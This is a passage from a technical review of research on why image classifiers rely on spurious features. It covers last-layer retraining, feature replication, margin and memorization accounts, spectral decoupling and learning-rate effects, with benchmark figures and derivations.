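Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this method to ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s that they had fine-tuned by ERM. They built a balanced set from held-out images by taking every image in the smallest group and the same number from each of the other groups. This gives 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA. Because a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations outnumber the images, they added a penalty that drives many weights to zero, and averaged ten classifiers fitted to different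 balanced subsets.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on balanced held-out data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%, so the balanced images are too few to teach a network about birds. The frozen layers must already have contained most of that information.

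### Outweighed rather than unused

Networks trained on Waterbirds do use the bird, but a conflicting background could outweigh it. Kirichenko and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time and kept the original output layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any minority images. The raw score for an ordinary image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In Shah and colleagues' slab experiments, by contrast, the complex features had essentially no effect on the raw scores.

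It also isn't clear that these networks preferred the background. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, close to that on the original task.

The networks trained without minority images give a cleaner comparison, because the two tasks then have the same training labels. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for classifying birds and 36.1% for classifying backgrounds. When the bird and background conflict, a prediction that is wrong for one is right for the other. If the two networks behaved alike, the two figures must come from different groups, with the networks following the bird on about 38% of images in one group and 64% in the other. That averages to almost no preference between bird and background. After pretraining, reliance on the background in Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of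 a bias toward it because it is simpler.

### Where the features come from

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare training methods, including group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% before retraining and 90.0% after, while ERM rose from 68.8% to 91.1%. After retraining, no method designed for robustness beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 percentage points on any of the six datasets. The advantage these methods had before retraining came mostly from better weights in the last layer.

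Architecture and pretraining made more difference. Across 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, those with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Convolutional networks and transformers followed the same trend. ConvNext, a large convolutional network, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

Much of the information about birds comes from pretraining. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% when Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. With a ConvNext pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same kinds of bird, fine-tuning raised the figure only from 94.0% to 94.3%. So the Waterbirds results mainly show that fine-tuning on a spurious correlation doesn't erase what a network already represents. They are much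 weaker evidence about whether a network would learn bird features from such data in the first place.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks from random weights on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The core feature was close to absent, but simplicity bias may not be the reason, since 4,795 images may be too few to learn about birds from scratch. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

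### What the balanced data contributes

A balanced set normally requires someone to label the groups. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried balancing only the classes. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 87.0% when they balanced the groups. On Waterbirds, the two figures were almost the same because the held-out images already show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

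LaBonte and colleagues narrowed the gap on CelebA by adjusting the last layer on held-out examples where the final network disagreed most with an earlier version of itself. These examples included more of the worst group, and worst-group accuracy reached 83.9%. The method needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out set, though they still used some group labels to choose its settings.

They also found a more puzzling result, which they called a "free lunch". They trained on 95% of the data and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing classes in both stages. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, although the groups were equally unbalanced in both parts. This seemed to suggest that ordinary training misweights features for some reason other than group imbalance.

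*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) largely resolves this puzzle. The researchers varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out sets. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was the more balanced of the two. They attribute much of the earlier gain to a form of class balancing that had weakened the comparison networks. They give a similar explanation for the method in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023), which retrains without group labels by giving more weight to poorly predicted examples, which tend to come from minority groups.

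This is relevant to why the network relies on the spurious feature. If a new output layer, fitted to data with the original imbalance, relies on that feature about as much as the original layer did, the weighting may be a reasonable response to the data.

A rough calculation for Waterbirds supports this. Suppose a network recognizes 94% of birds and 96% of backgrounds, about what Kirichenko and colleagues measured when they showed each alone. The background matches the bird in 95% of training images, so the recognized background indicates the right label about 91% of the time. The odds of being right are then about 16 to 1 for the bird and 11 to 1 for the background. When the two conflict, a classifier that treats them as independent evidence should favour the bird by only about 1.5 to 1, so even an unbiased output layer would often get such images wrong.

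### Many units for one feature

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* proposes the feature replication hypothesis, which is that networks learn complex features but represent simple ones in many more units of the layer below the output. The output layer would then rely mostly on the simple features because it receives many copies of them.

The evidence comes from a small convolutional network trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5 on coloured backgrounds. Colour predicted the label less well than shape did. Of the 32 units below the output, 26 were more than 90% correlated with colour, and only 4 were that strongly correlated with shape. The network scored 99.9% on data like its training set and 59.1% when the colours were random.

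To see why the number of copies matters, suppose colour and shape each give a value equal to the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus noise between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Colour appears in $d$ units and shape in one. The linear classifier with the largest margin for weights of a given length then gives every unit the same weight,

$$\frac{2}{d+1},$$

so colour gets $d$ times as much total weight as shape. The same reasoning applies to 26 colour units and 4 shape units. When the two conflict, colour contributes at least $26\times0.5=13$ (in units of the common weight) and shape at most $4\times1.5=6$. The classifier gets every such example wrong, although shape alone would classify all of them correctly.

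In this example, the first gradient step from zero weights gives every unit the same weight, so colour dominates from the start, even if the output layer never reaches the largest-margin solution. Real output layers may never reach it, and Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers were still far from it after ten times the usual number of steps.

Copying a feature increases its amplitude, so replication is a form of availability inside the network. Replication explains how the output layer can neglect a feature that the network has learned, but not why simple features get more units. One possible reason is the early clustering that Tsoy and Konstantinov proved, in which units gather around the directions that agree most strongly with the labels. The experiment also can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of area, because the colour filled the background.

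Retraining on balanced data should help because colour no longer predicts the label, however many units represent it. In the parity experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that retraining greatly reduced the output weights of units that encoded the spurious feature, relative to the weights of units that encoded the core feature.

### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that a linear layer could use the information, but not that training put it there. For example, no linear function of two inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$ computes their XOR. But there are only four possible input pairs, so an untrained layer of a few dozen random ReLU units will almost certainly represent them in a way that lets a linear probe recover any labelling, including XOR.

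As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on images of zeros and ones, then probed it for features it had never seen. Probe accuracy was 92.1% for coats versus dresses, 92.5% for sevens versus nines, and 61.4% for cars versus trucks. They compared these figures with probes of networks trained on paired images, in which the zero or one and the second picture both predicted the label perfectly. For sevens and nines, accuracy was higher after training on pairs, at about 99%, so the network had learned something about them. For clothes and vehicles, accuracy was about the same as in the control, so a figure of around 90% for clothes is little evidence that the network learned about them from the pairs.

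Tsoy and Konstantinov recovered the photograph's class with 45% accuracy from a network trained on ten-class pairs. The same caution applies here, since the class might also be recovered with better-than-chance accuracy from a network trained only on the digits.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. The signal may be too small for a regularized probe to pick up, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, or in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

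### What separates the cases

Kirichenko and colleagues used coloured digits to show how the result changes as counterexamples become rarer. They trained a small convolutional network to sort digits into five pairs, each with its own usual colour. When colour was not linked to the label, the network scored 94.5% on the worst group.

| Training images with the usual colour | Worst group, before retraining | Worst group, after retraining |
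|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 95%, the network mostly neglects a feature that it represents well. At 99.5% and above, the representation itself is worse.

Qiu and colleagues' analysis of two-class parities suggests why. Once the network makes the best use of a spurious feature that agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, the gradient towards the core feature is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 19% at $\lambda=0.95$, 2% at $\lambda=0.995$ and zero at $\lambda=1$.

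The gap in complexity matters most when there are no counterexamples to the shortcut. When the simple digit agreed with the label in every image, the network trained on pairs of digits still learned the harder digit, but the one trained on MNIST-CIFAR represented the photographs no better than the control. When the simple digit agreed with the label in only 99% of images, a probe recovered even the photographs almost as well as it did from a network trained on them alone.

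The correlation is weaker in CelebA, which shows that a small minority group doesn't imply a strong shortcut. Blond men are rare, but gender alone can't predict who is blond, so the network has to learn about hair colour to fit the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network without any blond men and still reached 89.0% after retraining the last layer on a balanced set that included them.

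The core feature is most likely to be absent when the shortcut is perfect, the core feature is much harder to learn, and training starts from random weights. Shah and colleagues' main experiments meet all three conditions. Last-layer retraining assumes that the network learns both features, but LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that theory doesn't yet justify this assumption. Their own theorem describes a case where the core feature stays suppressed as counterexamples to the shortcut become vanishingly rare.

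Pretraining can supply the core feature even when the shortcut perfectly predicts the training labels, as it did for Waterbirds. To test whether a pretrained feature would also survive training on MNIST-CIFAR, one could start with a network that already tells cars from trucks and probe for that distinction as training continues.

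## Failures that occur without a simpler spurious feature

A network can represent a core feature well and still rely more on a spurious one for reasons other than simplicity. Several researchers have built tasks on which ordinary training fails even though the spurious feature is no simpler than the core one, or is unrelated to the label.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks that should be easy. A linear function of the core feature gives the right label for every example, and the distribution of the core feature stays the same at test time. The spurious feature is a separate input with value $+B$ or $-B$, and it agrees with the label in only some training examples.

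In the simplest such task, the core feature is just $+1$ or $-1$. Call the two weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. An output margin of at least 1 on both groups requires

$$w_c+Bw_s\ge1\quad\text{and}\quad w_c-Bw_s\ge1.$$

Any use of the spurious feature forces $w_c$ above 1, so the smallest weights that work are $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$. Their direction also gives the largest margin for weights of a given length, so the largest-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature however strong the correlation is.

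This changes if the minority examples lie farther from the boundary. Suppose the core feature is $\pm0.5$ in the majority and $\pm2$ in the minority, with $B=1$. A classifier that uses only the core feature now needs $w_c=2$. With $w_c=0.8$ and $w_s=0.6$, the margins are

$$0.5(0.8)+0.6=1\quad\text{and}\quad 2(0.8)-0.6=1,$$

and the weight vector has length 1 instead of 2. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards this second classifier. If an example with a core value of 0.5 then appears with the spurious value reversed, its score is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, which is wrong, although the core feature alone would classify every example correctly.

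Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They measure it by the ratio $\kappa$ between the weight norm needed to fit the minority with the core feature alone and the norm needed to fit all the data that way. In the example, $\kappa=0.5/2=0.25$. For $B=1$, they prove that, up to a small correction,

$$1-2\sqrt\kappa\;\le\;w_s\;\le\;\frac1\kappa-1.$$

These bounds are loose (0 and 3 in the example), but they determine what happens at the extremes. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, reliance on the spurious feature disappears.

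A classifier may need smaller weights to fit the minority examples because there are few of them. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to random ReLU features of MNIST digits, the norm of the weights grew with the number of examples. They don't explain this growth, but suspect that larger samples contain harder examples. As the correlation in the training data got stronger, the same classifiers did worse when it was reversed.

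Changing which examples are hard would test this account against simplicity bias. Under this account, adding hard examples to the minority group should reduce reliance on the spurious feature, even though both features remain as complex as before.

### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent can take a very long time to reach the largest-margin classifier. Take the four-point task again with $B=1$, and let the spurious feature agree with the label in a share $p$ of examples. Under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, with weights starting at zero and infinitely small steps, the margins of the two groups at time $t$ satisfy

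$$e^{m_{\rm maj}}=1+2pt,\qquad e^{m_{\rm min}}=1+2(1-p)t.$$

The spurious weight is half the difference between the two margins, so it levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The core weight is half their sum and keeps growing like $\ln t$, which is slow. For $p=0.9$, the spurious weight is 17% of the core weight at $t=1{,}000$ and 8% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, so training a thousand times longer only about halves the spurious feature's relative influence. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic rate for all their easy tasks that have no geometric skew.

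In the four-point task, this lingering weight on the spurious feature causes no errors when the correlation reverses, because the core weight is always larger. For errors to occur at $t=1{,}000$, the correlation would have to reverse and the spurious feature would have to become about six times stronger.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, they included every image twice, once with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and once with one that didn't. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry or complexity of any feature, yet networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because the training set had only 5,000 distinct images and overall accuracy was low, and a network that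 recognizes objects poorly may rely on the spurious feature for that reason.

### Memorizing the minority

Networks trained on Waterbirds fit nearly all the minority training images but still misclassify many new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this depends on model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using a training loss that gives every group equal total weight. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Wide networks had no training error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%.

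Their explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that memorize few examples. In their linear model, each example has a core value, a spurious value and a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights corrects the prediction for that example and hardly affects the others. Each correction increases the weight norm.

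The core and spurious features are equally easy to learn, but the core feature is noisier. If its value has a standard deviation of 1 around $\pm1$, it has the wrong sign for 16% of examples, and a classifier that relies on it must memorize at least those. A classifier that relies on a nearly noiseless spurious feature needs to memorize only the minority, which is fewer examples if the minority is 5% of the data.

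The theorem built on this argument is less informative about ordinary training than it might seem, because it requires the minority to be at most 1 example in 2,001. At that share, with a core standard deviation of 1, even the best possible classifier for the training distribution would misclassify about 99.7% of the minority. Instead, the theorem explains why giving the minority more weight stops working, since reweighting doesn't change the largest-margin classifier once a model can fit every example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise proves a trade-off in which some reliance on a spurious feature can improve performance on the training distribution.

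Model size also has a different effect without reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM did poorly on the worst group at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger models trained by ERM did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset.

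*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates memorization more cleanly. In its experiment, the core feature was fully predictive, while the spurious one was five times larger and agreed with the label 90% of the time. When these were the only inputs, the model first used the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority of examples where the spurious one disagreed with the label. When each example also had its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorize the minority and never shifted. The two features were the same in both cases, so only the opportunity to memorize can explain the difference.

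Some evidence suggests that image networks behave the same way. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction on each Waterbirds training image depended on having trained on that image, and found greater dependence for minority images. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes such memorization to a small share of a network's neurons. In *Malign Overfitting* (2022), Wald, Yona and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, no classifier that fits all the training data with a positive margin can meet certain invariance conditions meant to prevent such failures. They also give an algorithm that meets these conditions by not fitting some examples.

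Simplicity bias could still be part of the cause, because memorization explains why a network keeps relying on a feature but not why it learned that feature first. The network might learn the spurious feature first because it is simpler, and memorization would then remove the pressure to learn anything else. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations used a spurious feature that was simpler than the core feature, but they trained on fresh examples, which rules out memorization, and the network eventually learned the core feature. Memorization and simplicity bias may therefore both be needed for a lasting failure when the spurious feature has exceptions.

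### The preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why models rely on shortcuts even when the core feature determines the label exactly. Their inputs have the form $(Bz,\,y,\,\delta)$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $z=\pm1$ is a shortcut that agrees with it 90% of the time, $B$ amplifies the shortcut, and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise. With 1,000 examples, 300 input dimensions and $B=10$, a linear model trained with logistic loss fitted every training example but had below 40% accuracy on data where the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed.

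They explain this by comparing weight norms. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a squared norm of 1. The alternative gets a margin of 1 on the majority from the shortcut, which costs only $1/B^2$. The shortcut then contributes $-1$ on each of the $k$ minority examples, so the noise has to contribute 2. With about $d$ noise inputs, the weights

$$w_\delta=\frac2d\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{minority}}y_i\delta_i$$

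do this approximately, and the total squared norm is about

$$\frac1{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}.$$

With 10,000 examples, 30 of them in the minority, $d=3{,}000$ and $B=10$, this comes to 0.05. The noise also disturbs the majority examples, and correcting for that raises the figure somewhat, though it stays well below 1. Puli and colleagues prove that the largest-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when $d$ and $B$ are large enough relative to $k$. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples.

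Their own experiment fits the explanation less well. It had about 100 minority examples, so the estimate is 1.34, and the model should favor the core feature. Slow convergence may partly explain the mismatch, because amplification makes the model learn the shortcut first and gradient descent then corrects the balance slowly.

The estimate also shows that amplification is essential, because with $B=1$ relying on the shortcut always requires a larger weight norm than relying on the core feature. Each feature in this model is a single coordinate, so the shortcut is preferred for its size rather than its simplicity. Puli and colleagues rightly present this as a case that a preference for linear over nonlinear features can't explain. They also object that simplicity bias describes only early training, but Morwani and colleagues' theorem about the infinite-training limit is a counterexample.

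If the cause is a preference for large margins, a loss that discourages them should help. With more examples than inputs, Puli and colleagues prove that the only linear classifier giving every example the same positive margin uses the core feature alone. They therefore propose margin-control losses, which are lowest at a moderate margin. One replaces the margin $m$ in the logistic loss with

$$m\left(1-\frac1{1+e^{-m/T}}\right),$$

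which rises until $m\approx1.28\,T$ and then falls. Another is spectral decoupling, the output penalty from the work on gradient starvation. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and the range across four margin-control losses. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones.

| Dataset | Group labels used for tuning | ERM | Margin control |
|---|---|---|---|
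| CelebA | yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CelebA | no | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | yes | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CivilComments | no | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat ERM on every dataset, though each figure averages only two runs. These gains support the margin account, but large margins are probably not the whole cause, because models trained with these losses still misclassified about a fifth of the worst group on Waterbirds.

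*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* gives a more pessimistic account of output penalties, but its analysis assumes widely scattered data. In Puli and colleagues' setup, the core feature has no noise. A strong output penalty approximates squared error, and when there are more examples than input dimensions, even squared error recovers a noiseless feature exactly. Margin control should therefore work best when the core feature has almost no noise.

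### Is a small norm a form of simplicity?

A defender of the simplicity-bias explanation could answer all these norm comparisons by saying that small weights are themselves a form of simplicity. This reply has some merit, because the norm of a linear function's weights is its slope, and smoothness is one of the usual measures of simplicity. The reply is not circular, because one can calculate the norms before training. It might also cover the original evidence, since Morwani and colleagues' proof that networks ignore nonlinear features also works by finding the largest margin for weights of a given size.

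But anyone who makes this reply gives up the premise that spurious features are simpler. In the geometric example, moving the minority examples closer to the boundary makes the best classifier ignore the spurious feature, even though that feature is still the same single coordinate. In Puli and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on the amplification, the number of exceptions and the number of noise inputs. A researcher could not determine any of these factors, or the position of the minority examples, by measuring the complexity of the two features.

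Other measures of simplicity, such as description length, give the opposite ranking. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the core rule classifies all the examples correctly, while the shortcut rule also needs a list of which 100 of the 1,000 examples are exceptions, which takes about 460 bits. By this measure, the model learned the more complex solution.

The reply explains something if "simplicity" means a small norm throughout, even when a small norm requires memorization. If the term can mean a small norm in one experiment and a short description in another, the reply fits almost any outcome. Rescaling the inputs can help separate the two meanings, because it changes the norm a feature requires but not the number of linear pieces it needs.

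### Features unrelated to the label

In the cases so far, the spurious feature predicts the training labels. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can also fail because of background features that are independent of the label. In the paper's data, the core features determine the label, and the background features lie in orthogonal directions. The background values are between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 at test time.

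A ReLU network can learn a background feature that carries no information about the class because its hidden units respond to some examples and not to others. Suppose a unit is active on all positive examples and on 10% of negative ones, and the background feature averages 0.5 in both classes. Positive examples push the unit's weight on that feature up in proportion to 0.5, while negative ones push it down in proportion to only 0.05, so the weight grows. In a linear network, every example contributes to the update and the two pushes cancel.

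This is harmless until the background changes. If the core features add 1 to the unit's input and the background adds 0.8, the total is 1.8. Reversing the background reduces it to 0.2, and a larger shift makes the unit output zero, so the network loses the core information. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained on fresh examples with weight decay has almost no loss on the training distribution but substantial loss after the shift. They also prove that a linear network learns almost nothing about the background.

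Contamination would be hard to count as simplicity bias, because a function that ignored the background would use fewer features and have a shorter description, and weight decay already penalizes the extra weights. A better reply is that contamination explains a different kind of failure. The theorem concerns background values that never occurred in training, whereas the Waterbirds test set mostly recombines familiar birds with familiar kinds of background.

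Nagarajan and colleagues had seen a similar failure in a ResNet. They added a line to CIFAR-10 images regardless of the label. When they made the line brighter at test time, accuracy fell by at least 27%. They attribute this to the line sharing an input channel with the object. Such sharing cannot occur in Zhang and colleagues' model because its features are orthogonal.

The evidence that contamination matters in deep networks is suggestive. When Zhang and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the label, visualizations of a ResNet's features showed clear differences in colour. They also trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and other robust pretrained models. The copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the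 originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the remaining gap, because the copies should have inherited the same correlations from the originals. But the copies only had to match the originals on the training images, so they could have learned simpler features that agree with the originals' on those images. Simplicity bias would then explain the remaining gap.

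## Changing the loss, the optimizer or the weight of examples

If a proposed mechanism makes networks rely on spurious features, altering it should reduce that reliance. Researchers have tried this by changing the loss, the learning rate and the weight of each training example.

### Penalizing large outputs

*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs (logits). The loss becomes

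$$\sum_i\left[\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac\lambda2 f(x_i)^2\right].$$

In the linearized theory, a response of size $z_j$ to feature $j$ adds $z_j^2/s_j^2$ to the squared length of the weights. Weight decay therefore makes it cheap to use a feature with high strength $s_j$. The same response adds $z_j^2$ to the squared outputs, whatever the feature's strength. With the new penalty, the strengths cancel in the equation for the gradient weights, and so do the terms that coupled one example to another:

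$$\dot\alpha_i=\eta\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i}-\frac{\alpha_i}\lambda\right].$$

Under spectral decoupling, every training example ends at the same margin $m^*$, which solves $1/(1+e^{m^*})=\lambda m^*$ and is about 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$. In the strongly coupled two-example case from the theory of gradient starvation, tripling one feature's strength raises the ratio between the two responses from 7 to about 23 under weight decay, but leaves it at 7 under spectral decoupling.

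This guarantee does not help in the earlier linear example, because colour and shape form a single singular direction there. The penalty shrinks the responses to both together, and shape still supplies only about 1% of the margin. The derivation also assumes that the network can set its output on each training example independently. Such a network could bring the minority examples to the common margin by memorizing them.

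On the crescent-shaped data, spectral decoupling did produce the curved boundary that other regularizers had not. Its results on images, from 2021, were also large:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour correlation reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| CIFAR-10, perturbed images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, perturbed images | 14.3% | 24.9% |

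For Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test environment, and they caution that access to it can't be assumed in general. To examine how the penalty worked, they also tested the networks on blank coloured images. The ordinary and penalized networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. The ordinary network's predictions had full confidence, while the penalized network's had an average entropy of 0.41. If that is in natural-log units, it corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, close to the 85% of training labels that colour predicts correctly. When an image contained a digit, this lower confidence in colour meant that the digit's shape could determine the prediction.

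But the penalized network's training accuracy was only 70.0%, well below what it could have achieved with colour alone. An unbiased learner would have relied on colour on this data, so the penalty did more than remove an excessive preference for it. Tuning on the test environment favoured settings that had this stronger effect.

The CelebA result is also hard to interpret because Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant with a separate penalty strength and target output for each class, and chose the four values that gave the best worst-group performance. The target was 2.5 for blond hair and 0.44 for the other class. These settings counteract the class imbalance, since only about 15% of the images show blond hair. The worst group is blond men, so predicting "blond" more often could raise the worst-group score without reducing reliance on gender.

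### Later comparisons and stronger attacks

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compares seven methods, using the same architecture and tuning procedure for every method on a given dataset. It also introduces Biased MNIST, a dataset in which each image shows a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties, including the digit's colour, its position and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit's class in 70% of training images. The table gives accuracy with all groups weighted equally. The last method, Learning from Failure, gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong.

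| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% |

Spectral decoupling did as well as group DRO on CelebA without using group labels in training, but made no difference on Biased MNIST. On CelebA, the methods did better on blond images but worse on non-blond ones, which supports the suspicion that some of them mainly shift predictions between the classes. The tuning problem also occurred outside CelebA. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) used the four-parameter variant too, and in one experiment tuned it directly on the test split.

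Biased MNIST also provided a direct test of availability. The networks barely used the digit's position until Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supplied pixel coordinates. The accuracy gap between images with the digit in its usual position and other images then rose from 2.2–8.7 percentage points to 11.1–25.6. Position predicted the label no better than before, so the networks relied on it more because it was easier to extract.

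The robustness result on CIFAR-10 depends on the strength of the attack. Researchers had already proposed the same output penalty as a defence called logit squeezing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with this penalty and added random noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 27.0% under a 10-step attack, 7.0% under a 400-step attack, and 1.7% when the longer attack restarted from 100 random points. On MNIST, more steps and restarts reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0%. They argue that the penalty makes the loss surface uneven, so gradient attacks get stuck even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

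*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty had accuracies of 0.3% and 0.0% under two strong attacks, compared with zero under both without it. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that random restarts did not significantly weaken one of its models, so the penalty's effect may depend on the exact settings.

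These studies predate spectral decoupling and didn't attack Pezeshki and colleagues' networks. Still, the increase from 30.1% to 67.7% is weak evidence of a larger margin. Even the ordinary network kept almost a third of its accuracy, which suggests the attack was small or weak.

Even where the penalty reduces reliance on a shortcut, this doesn't show that gradient starvation caused the reliance. The penalty also limits the preference for large margins, and Puli and colleagues attribute its gains to that effect.

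### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, changed only the learning rate. They trained most of their networks until the networks fitted every training example. Larger learning rates gave higher accuracy on data without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training became unstable. This held for parities, a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, and pairs of digits in which the spurious digit was brighter. A pretrained vision transformer also did better on the worst group in CelebA and Waterbirds with larger learning rates.

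Barsbey and colleagues propose that a network learns the shortcut first at any learning rate, but that large steps make its outputs grow quickly. The network then becomes confidently wrong on minority examples, which come to dominate the loss. With two classes, a 2.5% minority and a network that follows the shortcut, the shares are:

| Size of the margin | Minority's share of the loss | Minority's share of the total gradient weight |
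|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

A minority example's gradient weight cannot exceed 1, so most of the increase in the last column comes from majority examples losing influence. The same loss of signal causes gradient starvation.

In the idealized model from the XOR analysis, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of $\log(0.975/0.025)\approx3.7$, where the gradients from the majority and minority groups cancel. Step size may therefore matter, because small steps would approach this margin gradually, while large steps could overshoot it and temporarily let the minority's gradient dominate.

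The direct evidence for the mechanism is a strong correlation between networks' performance on unbiased data and the largest share of the batch loss that minority examples reached during training. A high learning rate could affect both quantities separately, so an experiment that limited the minority's loss while keeping the learning rate high would be more convincing.

Large learning rates don't help in every setting. Shah and colleagues tuned the learning rate, but their networks still relied on the noisy linear coordinate. In that data, the ambiguous examples lie close to the linear coordinate's threshold, so the network is less likely to misclassify them with high confidence. If Barsbey and colleagues are right, the learning rate should matter more when some examples clearly contradict the shortcut.

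### Using early errors to find the minority

Several methods let a network learn the shortcut, then use its mistakes to find minority examples without group labels. Learning from Failure trains two networks together. The first minimizes a generalized cross-entropy,

$$\frac{1-p^\gamma}{\gamma},$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct label. The gradient of this loss is $p^\gamma$ times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. At $\gamma=0.7$, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual gradient and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%. The first network therefore concentrates on examples it already classifies well, which amplifies its bias. The second network gives more weight to examples on which the first has a high loss.

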